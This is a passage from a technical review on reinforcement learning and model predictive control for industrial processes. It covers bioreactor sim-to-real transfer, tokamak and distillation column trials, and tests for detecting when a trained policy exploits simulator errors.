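A fair test of exploitation would train the policy in the same wrong model that MPC uses, then run both controllers on a separate plant. Neither should have information about the future that it would lack in practice. MPC should include the features engineers would normally add, namely an offset correction for steady errors and, where uncertainty is large, the back-off used in stochastic MPC, which the MPC benchmark in the lutein study lacked. The policy should have randomized training or an uncertainty penalty. Both controllers should get the same tuning effort, and RL should be trained with several random seeds.

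The model errors should also vary in size, sign and kind. Schulte and colleagues tested one pair of wrong rate constants, which overstated the yield, but none that understated it. Small errors in rate constants are easier to correct than a missing reaction.

*Quantitative Comparison of Model-Free Reinforcement Learning and Data-Driven Model Based Optimal Control* (2022), a conference abstract, proposes a design that meets some of these conditions. It would compare MPC that uses only models fitted to process data (a linear model, a Gaussian process and neural differential equations) with RL that learns a policy from process data without a model. The processes are a stirred-tank reactor, a distillation column, a bioprocess and a polymerization. The criteria are control performance, data needs, sensitivity to settings and how often constraints are violated, but the abstract reports no results.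 Because RL learns directly from the process, this design would compare how well each method uses data, and would not test a policy trained in a faulty simulator.

### When does each method do better?

Schulte and colleagues summarize two earlier studies in which the answer depended on the size of the error. In adaptive cruise control for cars, RL beat MPC when modelling errors were large and matched it when they were small. On a cart with a pendulum, nonlinear MPC was better if engineers could remove the uncertainty by measuring the system's parameters. If they could not, RL did better once the model error was large enough.

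For a process plant, the case for MPC over reinforcement learning is stronger when the MPC model's equations are roughly right, the important quantities are measured, and the plant responds slowly compared with the control interval. Most remaining errors then act like a slowly changing bias, which an offset-free controller can remove. The reactor with wrong reaction rates is an example, and MPC performed better than reinforcement learning there without any correction.

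The case for RL is stronger when it can learn from the plant itself or from a simulator much more accurate than any model MPC could solve in time. On/off decisions, as in district cooling, can make the MPC problem take too long to solve exactly, but a simulator can include them easily. RL can also train on random disturbances that a basic MPC controller ignores, although stochastic MPC reduces that advantage.

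The comparisons do not settle which method is more vulnerable when engineers have only one imperfect simulator and the most profitable operating point is at a limit the plant has never approached. Both methods would move toward the same false optimum. Offset-free MPC would correct itself after the first violation if the plant was stable and the limited quantity was measured, while an ordinary RL policy might stay above the limit. Near a reactor runaway, the first violation could leave either method unable to recover.

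## Can policies trained on kinetic models be transferred to real bioreactors?

Both RL and MPC depend on a model, and models of living cultures are among the least reliable in process engineering. A kinetic model describes a culture with a few equations for how fast the cells grow, take up nutrients and make product, usually fitted to a handful of batches. Researchers have proposed several ways to transfer a policy from such a model to a real culture. Most of the studies below tested their policies only in simulation, sometimes in the same model used for training. One used records from a real plant but never let the policy control it.

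### Why living cultures are hard to model

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Bioprocess Optimization*, consider plant-model mismatch inevitable in bioprocesses. Reactions inside the cells interact with the flow of the surrounding liquid, and small changes in operating conditions can alter the outcome. Often even the correct form of the model equations is uncertain.

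In a constructed example, an engineer uses the Monod equation, in which growth rises with the nutrient concentration S (in g/L) and gradually levels off. The real culture also slows down when there is too much nutrient:

$$\mu_{\text{model}} = 0.1\,\frac{S}{1+S},\qquad \mu_{\text{culture}} = 0.1\,\frac{S}{1+S+S^2/16}$$

Here μ is the growth rate per hour. The table shows how much the cells multiply in 24 hours if feeding holds S constant.

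| Nutrient | Growth in the model | Growth in the culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g/L | 3.3-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 4 g/L | 6.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| 20 g/L | 9.8-fold | 2.8-fold |

If operators have never raised the substrate concentration above 1 g/L, the modelled and real growth rates differ by at most 3% in their data, which measurement error would easily hide. A policy trained in the model would feed up to the highest concentration allowed. At 20 g/L, the real culture would grow more slowly than it did under the operators.

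More data would help, but batches are slow. In the simulated algae process that several studies use, a batch lasts ten days, so one tank completes about 36 batches a year. The reward often arrives only at harvest. In the algae process, the policy sets two controls 12 times per batch, so the harvest result is its only feedback on 24 decisions.

Reinforcement learning still has an advantage over MPC. Espinel‐Ríos and colleagues point out that MPC has to differentiate the model, which is often impractical when the equations are stiff, stochastic or piecewise.

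### Adapting the policy on the plant

Petsagkourakis and colleagues train in two stages. They first train a policy on a preliminary kinetic model, then continue training it on batches from the plant. Both stages use the policy gradient, which estimates how the average return J changes with the network's weights θ:

$$\nabla_\theta E[J] = E\Big[J(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t\mid x_t)\Big]$$

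Here τ is one complete batch, and π_θ(u_t | x_t) is the probability that the policy chooses action u_t in state x_t. The probability of a batch also depends on how the plant responds, but that part does not contain θ, so it drops out of the gradient. The gradient can therefore be estimated from batches and their returns without knowing the plant's equations.

The policy is a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier measurements and actions. In the second stage, only its last layers change. Retraining fewer weights takes fewer batches, and Petsagkourakis and colleagues report much faster adaptation than with their earlier version of the method. However, the frozen layers keep what they learned from the kinetic model. If they discard a measurement that did not matter in that model, the retrained layers may be unable to recover it.

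All three case studies were simulated, and one had equations that change abruptly. A more complex process model with added disturbances stood in for the plant, so the policy faced equations it had not trained on. The plant stage lasted 25 rounds of updating (epochs). On a real plant running ten-day batches in one tank, 25 epochs would take 250 days at one batch per epoch and nearly 14 years at 20.

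Adaptation also needs variation in the actions, because the gradient is estimated by comparing batches in which the policy acted differently. The policy therefore draws each action from a normal distribution whose variance sets the amount of exploration. Suppose the policy in the nutrient example starts at 20 g/L, where each extra g/L reduces the harvest by about 2.7%, and harvests vary randomly by 10%. If the policy varies the nutrient level between batches with a standard deviation of 1 g/L, it takes about 54 batches before the estimated slope is twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 3 g/L it takes about six, but each batch is riskier.

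### Safety margins tuned in simulation

Adaptation does not stop the early batches from breaking a limit. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) adds safety margins, called back-offs, before the policy leaves the simulator. It first trains a policy without back-offs and simulates it many times. The initial back-off for each constraint is the gap between the constraint's average value and a high percentile. As in the lutein study, Bayesian optimization then scales the back-offs until a statistical lower bound on the probability of meeting every constraint reaches the target.

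The test case is the algae process mentioned above, in which *Arthrospira platensis* makes the blue pigment phycocyanin. The policy sets the light and the nitrate feed, and must keep nitrate below 800 mg/L and phycocyanin at no more than 1.1% of the biomass. In one version the model's equations were known, with 10% uncertainty in three growth parameters. In the other, a Gaussian process learned the dynamics from eight simulated batches.

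Pan and colleagues treated the same process with Q-learning, which picks each action by maximizing a learned value function Q. They added a network G_j for each constraint that predicts the worst violation still to come after an action. At each step, the controller solves

$$\max_u\; Q(x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_j(x,u)+b_j\le 0$$

where b_j is the back-off. Their second process was a semi-batch chemical reactor with limits on temperature and volume.

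| Simulated process | Target for meeting all limits | Without back-off | With back-off | Product lost to back-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phycocyanin, known equations (policy gradient) | 99% | 51% | 100% | 2% |
| Phycocyanin, Gaussian process (policy gradient) | 95% | 24% | 97% | 11% |
| Phycocyanin, known equations (Q-learning) | 99% | 18% | 99% | 2% |
| Chemical reactor, known equations (Q-learning) | 90% | 56% | 91% | 22% |

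Back-offs reduced performance only slightly when the equations were known and the process tolerated errors. They reduced it far more with a model learned from eight batches, and in the reactor, where temperature was the difficult limit. Pan and colleagues' nonlinear MPC met the limits in only 47% of phycocyanin batches and 34% of reactor batches. As in the lutein study, that MPC used average parameter values and no back-off, so we can learn little from the comparison about MPC as engineers would normally set it up.

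These probabilities hold only for the model that produced them. When the equations were known, the policies were trained and tested on the same equations with the same parameter uncertainty. In the Gaussian-process case, the test batches most likely came from the Gaussian process too, because the algorithm uses samples from it to calculate the back-offs.

The protection in the phycocyanin model is narrow because all three uncertain parameters affect growth, while the constant that sets the rate of product formation is fixed. For a given light and nitrate schedule, the product concentration is exactly proportional to that constant. If the real culture's constant were 5% higher, the ratio of product to biomass would be 5% higher throughout the batch, and a policy running close to the 1.1% limit could cross it. A policy that measures the product might react, but it did not encounter this case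 in training.

Engineers could not obtain the same assurance from the real plant, because showing with 99% confidence that at least 99% of batches meet the limits takes 459 batches without a violation, or more than 12 years of ten-day batches in one tank. Training on the plant would be even less practical, since Pan and colleagues' training settings amount to 200,000 simulated batches.

How cautious a policy needs to be therefore depends on how many real batches its model is based on. *Policy Optimization in Dynamic Bayesian Network Hybrid Models of Biomanufacturing Processes* (2021) examines this for a fermentation of the yeast *Yarrowia lipolytica*, using a simulator that combines a kinetic model with random noise and draws on data from eight laboratory batches. Allowing for uncertainty in the learned model helped most when random variation was high and observations were few. The policies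 were again tested only in the simulator, not in a real bioreactor.

### Sharing control in the first batches

The first plant batch is the most dangerous, because the policy still contains every error it learned from the model. In the nutrient example, it would feed at 20 g/L and harvest less than the operators did. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Lin, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by pairing the policy with a conventional controller that gradually hands control over to it.

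The conventional part is iterative learning control (ILC), an established method for processes that repeat. It predicts the next batch from the last one:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Psi_u\,\Delta u_{k+1} + \text{random terms}$$

Here x_k is the whole state trajectory of batch k, Δu is the planned change in the inputs, and Ψ_u is the model's estimate of the effect of that change. x_k already includes any disturbance that recurs in every batch, so the controller does not have to model it. A Kalman filter, which weighs predictions against noisy measurements, estimates the states between batches and within each one.

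Before going online, the policy learns to copy the ILC controller's actions. It does not search the model for high returns, which removes one opportunity for exploitation. On the plant, the method blends the two actions as RL-AR does, with a weight θ on the ILC action:

$$u = \theta\,u_{\mathrm{ILC}} + (1-\theta)\,u_{\mathrm{RL}},\qquad \theta = \left(1-e^{-1.1\,|u_{\mathrm{RL}}-u_{\mathrm{ILC}}|}\right)\frac{K-k}{K}$$

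where k is the batch number and K is 1,000. In the first batch, a policy that asks for 5 L/s more cooling water than ILC gets only 0.02 L/s more. By the formula, the applied flow can't differ from ILC's by more than about 0.33 L/s, on a scale that runs from 0 to 10. By batch 500, the same request gets through at about half strength, and after batch 1,000 nothing restrains the policy.

Lin and colleagues tested on a simulated chemical reactor with one-hour batches, not a bioreactor. Handing control to the policy would take about six weeks with one-hour batches run back to back, but 27 years with ten-day batches. A shorter schedule would give the policy control after fewer batches.

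The protection is also limited by the quality of the ILC controller. Lin and colleagues made the reactor's cooling water 5 K colder than the model assumed, which is the kind of repeating error that ILC is designed to remove. An error in Ψ_u is more serious. Above 4 g/L in the nutrient example, more feed reduces growth in the culture, but the kinetic model predicts an increase. An ILC controller that tried to raise the harvest with this model would add nutrient after every batch with a low harvest.

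### A digital twin of a full-scale digester

*Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* (Yunus, Jalla and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real bioreactor. It studied a wastewater facility in the southeastern United States with five heated 3,785 m³ digesters, where microbes break down sludge without oxygen and release biogas. Too much feed can make acids build up faster than the microbes consume them, and the process may then fail. The policy chooses two daily feed volumes, one of thickened sludge and one of fats and food-industry waste.

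The digital twin, a simulator of the specific facility, was built from standard digestion kinetics. It was calibrated to reproduce the system's overall behavior, including retention time, effluent quality and biogas yield, without trying to identify individual kinetic parameters. The simulation was driven by 3.7 years of records of the incoming wastewater, with 2.7 years used for training and one year kept for testing.

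The training algorithm, batch-constrained Q-learning, favors actions similar to those in its data. This limits exploitation of model errors but also prevents the policy from finding strategies far from past practice. The reward was the day's biogas, minus a penalty if acidity left a safe range. Yunus and colleagues treated each simulated day as a complete episode to keep model errors from compounding, so the policy could not learn that heavy feeding today might sour the digester next week.

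In the simulated test year, the policy produced 0.35% more biogas than the recorded operation. Yunus and colleagues then used one year of actual plant records, in which 30% to 40% of the values were missing and had to be estimated. For each day, they kept the recorded digester state and used a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar simulated days, to estimate how much biogas each controller's feed would give.

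These predictions were far too high. For the operators' actual feeding, the nearest-neighbour model predicted 13,372 m³ of biogas a day, but the plant had produced 9,547. Yunus and colleagues drew 20,000 values from the observed ratios of measured to predicted biogas, which had a median of 0.737, and multiplied each controller's yearly total by each value.

| Controller | Predicted (m³/day) | Scaled to the plant (m³/day) | Share of draws above measured output |
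|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' actual feeding | 13,372 | 9,850 | 53.5% |
| Rules based on acidity | 13,496 | 9,941 | 55.9% |
| RL policy | 13,307 | 9,802 | 52.4% |
| Greedy choice of each day's feed | 17,236 | 12,697 | 88.1% |

The paper reports a possible gain of 2.7% for the policy, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.06 million m³ a year to a gain of 1.43 million. The 2.7% comes from comparing a scaled prediction for the policy with the operators' measured production. The scaled prediction for the operators' own feeding is also higher than that measurement, by 3.2%, so the policy's predicted production is 0.5% lower than the operators'. Yunus and colleagues conclude that the gain is not distinguishable from zero, and that an improvement would have to be about 21% to be detected with 80% confidence.

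The scaling cannot reveal exploitation either, because it multiplies every controller's total by the same set of ratios and so never changes their order. The greedy controller is the most likely case of exploitation, since it picked each feed to maximize the prediction of the same model that scored it. Some of its 29% advantage may therefore be model error. Yunus and colleagues treat that advantage as a theoretical ceiling and consider the controller's abrupt feed changes unsafe to use.

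The plant also differed from the twin's training data, with the sludge's solids content outside the simulated range on 97.3% of days. On its own, the policy cut the fats and food waste too far, so a separate layer of operating rules corrected 87.7% of its daily commands. The results therefore reflect those rules as much as the policy.

Keeping the recorded states fixed also made acidity identical for every controller, so Yunus and colleagues ran separate seven-day forecasts. In these, the policy stayed within the safe limits and the greedy controller caused larger swings. Sludge stays in these digesters for 14 to 16 days, so the forecasts could have missed slower failures.

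The policy never controlled the plant. Yunus and colleagues suggest first running it in shadow mode, where operators see its recommendations but still choose the feed themselves.

### Has such a policy controlled a living culture?

No policy in these studies controlled a living culture. According to Yunus and colleagues, earlier work on RL for digesters also relied on simulated environments, without systematic checks against real plant trajectories.

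Gil, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2026) report a real deployment in an industrial photobioreactor, a vessel that grows microorganisms with light. The paper's title mentions behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy an existing controller and can be done using only that controller's records. Successfully deploying a cloned policy is evidence that a learned policy can control a real culture, but not that a policy optimized in a kinetic model will transfer to one.

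## What have trials on real equipment shown?

Researchers have run policies trained in simulators or learned models on fusion machines, a distillation column and coal-fired power units, and most of these policies largely worked. They were usually less accurate on the equipment than in simulation, and on one tokamak the policy that did better in the simulator did worse on the machine. Nobody traced a failure in these trials to a particular model error that training had exploited. Most of the trials also asked a policy to hold a target, which gives it less opportunity to exploit model errors than maximizing profit near a limit.

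### Magnetic control of the TCV tokamak

An elongated plasma in a tokamak can drift out of position within milliseconds unless the magnetic coils respond. In 2022 a team from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained policies in simulation and ran them on the center's TCV tokamak without further training. Each policy read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

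The simulator computes the balance between magnetic forces and plasma pressure, but it does not model how heat and current spread through the plasma. A few free parameters represent the missing physics. For each episode, the team drew three of them at random from ranges based on past experiments: the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure relative to the magnetic pressure, and the safety factor at its center, which controls how sharply the current peaks there. The policy did not receive these values as input. The team also added noise and delays to the simulated sensors, and delays and voltage offsets to the simulated power supplies.

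Random variation does not help where every version of the simulator is wrong, so the team steered training away from conditions it knew the simulator modeled poorly. Some of these conditions ended the simulated run with a large penalty, and others lowered the reward at each step. For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero current when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is low. The team found this hard to model, so it rewarded the policy for keeping coil currents away from zero. The policy learned to request a high voltage whenever a current had to change direction, which avoided stuck coils on the tokamak. MOReL's HALT state works similarly, but it finds unreliable regions from disagreement between networks. The TCV team relied on its knowledge of the machine, which covers only errors people have already noticed.

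Tracey (2023), speaking for the team in the talk *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported that deployment "mostly just worked" but that a successful agent had required simulator upgrades. He did not name the upgrades in his slides. In one documented change, the team replaced an early model of the plasma current, which assumed nearly steady operation, with one that follows rapid changes better.

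In a demonstration that changed the plasma's current, position and shape, the root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA for the current and 0.75 cm for the shape, within the 5 kA and 2 cm that the team considered reasonable goals. One unwanted behavior came from the reward. The policy used other coils to do part of the work of one of the two ohmic coils, which drive the plasma current, and this put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The simulator modeled the magnetic effect correctly, but the reward ignored the forces, so the team added a term that kept the two ohmic currents close together. The 2022 work guarded against model exploitation and reported no cases of it.

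### Better in the simulator, worse on the tokamak

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, tried to make the TCV policies more accurate. The original reward stopped rising once the shape error fell below about half a centimeter, while a stricter version kept rising until the error reached zero. They then ran three policies on TCV, each for one discharge, with the task of holding a fixed plasma shape.

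| Policy | Shape error in the simulator | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in the simulator but raised it by almost a quarter on the tokamak. In the factory heating network studied by Lademann and colleagues, the RL controller was cheaper than the existing rules only in simulation. These two results are the closest that trials on real equipment have come to showing exploitation.

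The evidence is still weak. The difference in shape error on TCV is 0.17 cm, while post-discharge reconstructions of the plasma's boundary typically match camera images to about 1 cm. Some of the reconstruction error probably cancels, because the same program was used for all three discharges. Shape error is also only one part of the training reward, and the full returns could rank differently.

Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the stricter policy tolerated this less well. The error was small at first and grew during the discharge, which fits that explanation. If they are right, the policy became more precise in simulation but less robust. Exploitation is only an inference from the observed reversal.

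In a second test, the policy had to move two X-points, places where the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section vanishes, close together. The 2022 policy's tracking error was 3.46 cm in simulation and 3.66 cm on TCV. A stricter reward for X-point position cut the error to 0.27 cm in simulation but only to 1.74 cm on TCV. The TCV figure covers only the time the policy was in control. About 0.58 seconds after it took over, vertical oscillations grew and the plasma disrupted.

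Tracey and colleagues also took two shortcuts that could have created false rewards. They loosened the solver's error tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which made training two to three times faster without significantly changing control in the simulator. They also split long episodes into shorter pieces that ran in parallel. Each piece could start from a state that didn't match the end of the one before, which in effect reset the coil currents. They recognized that a policy could learn to ramp the coils aggressively, because the reset would come before the currents reached their limits. They therefore kept some simulators running full episodes, and neither the simulations nor a TCV discharge showed any sign of the problem.

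### A simulator with the wrong heating

At the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies to hold a fixed plasma shape and ran them on the machine without further tuning. In the simulations for the first set of policies, particle beams did not heat the plasma, and its temperature fell during each episode. These simulations started at random temperatures to represent hotter and colder plasmas.

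On the real machine, the beams kept heating the plasma. In a three-second test, longer than any training episode, the policy held the plasma's center on target, but the outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to higher plasma pressure combined with 15% lower total coil currents. Over several discharges, the first policies' shape errors grew as the pressure rose.

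The second set of policies trained on simulated temperature and density profiles that stayed constant during each episode and were multiplied by a random factor of up to 4. These policies held the shape to within 1.5 cm and the center to within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the position of the center. A better treatment of heating in the simulator probably explains much of the improvement, but the second set also started from 2,230 recorded plasma states, compared with 119 for one of the first policies.

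The largest remaining error was in the height of the X-point, which was typically off by 4 cm, compared with 0.4 cm horizontally. The X-point's position depends on how current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which training did not control. Subbotin and colleagues conclude that differences between the simulator and the experiment were the main limit on precision. These were ordinary mismatches, in which the policies performed poorly in conditions that training had left out, and nothing suggests that they had learned to exploit a simulator error. The tests measured how well each policy met its targets on the machine, so they cannot show whether the simulator ranked the policies correctly.

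### A policy trained on 18 years of records

Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, trained a policy for the DIII-D tokamak using neural networks in place of a physics simulator. They fitted the networks to 15,534 discharges from 18 years of operation. The policy sets the total power and torque of the particle beams to reach targets for normalized pressure (plasma pressure relative to magnetic pressure) and for the difference in rotation speed between two layers of the plasma.

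They decided against an uncertainty penalty like MOPO's for two reasons. Choosing its size would have required trials on the tokamak, and their model often stayed accurate for a whole discharge, whereas MOPO uses its models for only one or five steps. They used three other safeguards:

- Training drew its model at random from a large family of networks fitted to the records, so the policy had to cope with many versions of the plasma.
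- They kept each predicted quantity, and its change per step, between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the data, because predictions occasionally exploded.
- They compared candidate policies in separate models that had also been fitted to discharges withheld from the training models.

These safeguards do not make the model accurate. On the most recent tenth of the discharges, its one-step predictions explained 46% of the variation in normalized pressure, and its uncertainty estimates were overconfident.

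Before testing the policy, Char and colleagues used the model to find the best constant beam power and torque. On DIII-D, the normalized pressure came very close to its target of 1.75. The rotation difference fell short of its target, as the model had predicted. Because these settings were chosen for scoring best in the model, a large exploitable error would probably have shown up as a gap between prediction and result. But the search covered only two numbers, so it had far less room to find errors than policy training has.

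The trained policy had more trouble. It raised the beam power to follow increasing pressure targets, overshot the last one slightly and began to oscillate. The plasma then disrupted. Char and colleagues later found a bug that made the beam power change by more than the policy had requested when the beams were heavily used. They think the bug may have caused the oscillation. On the machine, the policy also sent requests about every 10 milliseconds, while each step in the training model lasted 100 milliseconds. In a separate test, the policy followed the rotation targets poorly.

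Char and colleagues replayed the experiments in the learned models. In many of the sampled models, the higher pressure target of 2.5 was unreachable, so the policy kept adding power. In the models where the target was reachable, the policy hit it without overshoot or oscillation. The replay supports the beam bug as a cause but does not rule out other differences between the models and the plasma. Char and colleagues guarded against exploitation and did not identify any.

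### A distillation column with simulated rain

Evidence from chemical plants is scarcer. *Sim-to-real transfer in reinforcement learning-based, non-steady-state control for chemical plants* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) presents a framework to address the gap between the training simulator and the real plant when the plant is changing state, such as during a move to a different product purity. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) further describes the framework and its trial.

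The framework uses three RL agents. The first adjusts the simulator's parameters until its output matches the plant's measurements, which gives an estimate of conditions inside the plant. The second starts from that estimate and plans the operation in the simulator. The third corrects the planned actions while the plant runs, to reduce the gap between the plan and the measurements.

The framework was tried on a real column that separates methanol from water at a Mitsui Chemicals center for training plant operators, with the column's operator-training simulator as the model. While the framework was changing the product's purity, water sprayed on the column cooled it suddenly, as heavy rain would. With the third agent's corrections, the operation followed the plan adequately.

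The trial shows that feedback can compensate for a disturbance. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because the third agent steers the plant towards the second agent's plan. If that plan depended on a simulator error, the corrections would push towards a state the plant could not reach.

The first agent can also match the column's temperatures by making the wrong correction to the simulator. More heat loss to the air and an error in the steam meter can produce the same temperatures, so Kubosawa and colleagues warn against adjusting both at once. When they tested this agent on a day of records from the real column, its estimates of the feed's purity had a mean squared error of 3.98 after training on simulated data alone. Adding plant records to the training reduced the error to 2.28. An ordinary neural network trained on the same simulated data to predict purity directly had an error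 of 299, but unlike the agent, it did not run the simulator alongside the plant and correct it every five minutes.

In a later rain experiment, Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka ran only MPC on the real column, because opportunities for plant experiments were limited (*Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using Neural ODE Replicas of Dynamic Simulators*). For comparison, they tested the RL policy in the simulator, using the heat losses estimated from the MPC run. The policy restored the temperatures slowly, and the bottom product was off specification for a long time. With MPC on the real column, the bottom product's purity also left the acceptable range, but only slightly.

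Kubosawa and colleagues discuss the slow response as a sim-to-real problem. But the policy ran in the same kind of simulator it was trained in, so a difference between simulator and plant cannot be the direct cause. The disturbance may have differed from those in training, or the reward may have given too little weight to fast recovery. Exploitation was neither tested for nor observed in any of the distillation work.

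### Coal-fired power units

Zhan and colleagues report that DeepThermal, their system for coal-fired power units, went into service at four large power plants in China and improved combustion efficiency. Its simulator was a neural network fitted to operating records. During training, the system discarded simulated steps where the network was too sensitive to its inputs and penalized steps that did not resemble the records.

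These restrictions catch different errors. In the heated reactor, the model's temperature rises by 10 K per unit of u within the data but by only 7.75 K per unit at the false optimum of u = 5.25, so a test for excessive sensitivity would not flag the region that training exploits. The penalty for unfamiliar conditions would apply there, because the operators never went above u = 3.

DeepThermal is unusual because its reported gains come from real plants. These results do not show how much the restrictions against exploitation contributed to the gains, or whether they were necessary, since testing that would require running an unrestricted policy on a power unit.

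### Why are documented cases so rare?

To observe exploitation, a trial needs at least two controllers, each scored both in the model and on the equipment, and few trials have that design. Process Worldwide's *Next-Gen Control Technology AI Autonomously Runs Chemical Plant for 35 Days* reports a field trial of an RL algorithm developed by the automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa had already tested the algorithm on a training system in 2019 and on a simulation of an entire plant in 2020, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Yokogawa, JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* (2022). Five weeks of autonomous operation is good evidence that the controller works, but a trial of one controller can't show whether a simulator would have ranked it above a better one.

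Many studies include no trials on real equipment. Char and colleagues point to an earlier feedback controller for the JT-60 tokamak whose developers trained and tested it in the same simulator. Mohammadi and colleagues tested their wastewater policies the same way, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors would have looked like an improvement. The "sim2real" results of Liang and colleagues also come from a simulation.

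Access to equipment is also limited. Char and colleagues did not have time to compare their policy with DIII-D's existing controllers. Subbotin and colleagues could switch their policy on only near the end of a discharge, to avoid disturbing other experiments. Yunus and colleagues' digester policy never controlled the plant. Engineers also rightly reject policies that behave strangely in simulation, so there is no record of what those policies would have done on the plant.

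Some failures on real equipment probably go unpublished. The most candid accounts of lost control come from research tokamaks, where a disruption is an accepted risk and part of the scientific result. A chemical company whose controller spoiled a batch or tripped a reactor has little reason to publish the details. Nobody knows how many such cases exist, so the small number of published failures doesn't show that the failure rate is low.

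The tasks in these trials may also make exploitation less common. A policy that holds a plasma shape cannot score better than perfect tracking, as in the water-tank experiment of Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren. On TCV, the simulator's ranking failed only when policies were trained to gain the last fraction of a centimeter of accuracy. Char and colleagues note that the physics of plasma shape is also better understood than other aspects of the plasma. A policy that maximizes yield or profit has no such limit on its simulated score. Among the trials on real equipment, the factory heating network and DeepThermal come closest to this kind of task.

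## How can exploitation be detected before a policy reaches the plant?

An engineer can look for exploited errors long before any trial on equipment. The easiest checks need only the training simulator. Tightening solver tolerances and checking material balances reveals numerical errors, and running full simulated episodes reveals whether the value function overestimates returns. Finding errors in the model's equations or fitted parts requires outside evidence from a second simulator, plant records or the running plant.

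### Scoring the policy in a second simulator

The most direct test is to run the policy in a simulator that wasn't used to train it and compare its returns in the two simulators. Suppose the heated reactor's reward is u, minus 1 for every kelvin above 350 K, and a second simulator has the right equation. The table shows the policy as training raises u.

| Input u | Return in the training model | Return in the second simulator | Gap |
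|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 5.25 | 5.25 | 2.75 | 2.5 |

The gap between the return predicted by the model and the return measured outside it opens only near the end of training, so a test on an early version of the policy would miss it. Engineers should record both returns throughout training and watch for a predicted return that keeps rising while the measured return falls, as happened when Kurutach and colleagues trained a swimming robot in a model made of a single neural network.

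A large gap alone doesn't prove exploitation. In the digester study by Yunus and colleagues, the model greatly overpredicted biogas even for the operators' own feeding, which nobody had optimized in that model. The existing controller therefore needs to be scored in both simulators too. In the table, operators at u = 3 earn 3 in both. The trained policy beats them in the training model but loses to them in the second simulator. This reversal is exploitation by definition, provided the second simulator is right.

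Comparing a policy's scores in two simulators misses any error that both share. A second model fitted to the same operators' records could contain the same false term, and the scores would show no gap. The second simulator is most useful when it is built from different information, such as physical equations if the first was fitted to records. Repeated use also weakens the test. If an engineer scores 200 versions of a policy in the second simulator and keeps the best, the choice favors versions that this simulator scores too highly, so a fair final score requires a third simulator.

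*Dream-MPC* tracked the gap during training on its simulated pendulum task. It attributes the small differences to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step, and warns that its models of other tasks may be less accurate. Because it plots the average difference, overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The controller also averaged only 147 of a possible 1,000 points on this task in the version the check appears to use, so a gap that looks small on the full scale could still be a large share of the return.

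### Checking the policy against plant records

The next test is whether the policy stays within conditions the plant has experienced. The test must cover combinations of values, not only each variable's range. In the wastewater example, the controller always sets the extra dose equal to the phosphate excess. A policy that gives no extra dose when the excess is 1 mg/L combines two values that each appear in the records, but never together.

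*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* gives a score for detecting unfamiliar combinations of situation and action. The method finds the ten recorded situations most like the present one and measures how far the planned action lies from the actions taken in them. This distance makes up 65% of the score, and the unfamiliarity of the situation makes up the rest. A plan counts as supported if its score is at or below the 90th percentile of scores for a set of recorded plans.

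The check can flag safe actions and pass unsafe ones that closely resemble past operation, because it measures distance from the data rather than model error. In the heated reactor, it would flag both the exploited input of 5.25 and the best safe input, 5, because the operators never went above 3.

### Retraining on fresh simulators

Domain randomization creates its own form of optimism. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a policy optimized on a finite set of simulators looks better on that set than on the whole distribution. If Ĵₙ is the average return over n sampled simulators, the simulation optimization bias is

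$$b = E\big[\max_\pi \hat J_n(\pi)\big] - \max_\pi E_\xi\big[J(\pi;\xi)\big] \ge 0$$

Hobbs and Hepenstal proved in 1989 that linear optimization with uncertain coefficients is biased towards optimism. This happens even if the errors average to zero, because maximizing selects for favorable errors.

Nobody can compute b directly, since it depends on the best policy for the entire distribution. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much return a trained policy gives up compared with that best policy. Their algorithm, SPOTA, works as follows:

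1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a fresh set and continue training a copy of the candidate on it, which gives a reference policy. Do this several times, with a new set each time.
3. Score the candidate and each reference on that reference's simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise.
4. Where the candidate beats a reference, look for a better reference. If there is none, count the difference as zero.
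5. Resample the differences to get an upper confidence bound on their average. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise return to step 1 with more simulators.

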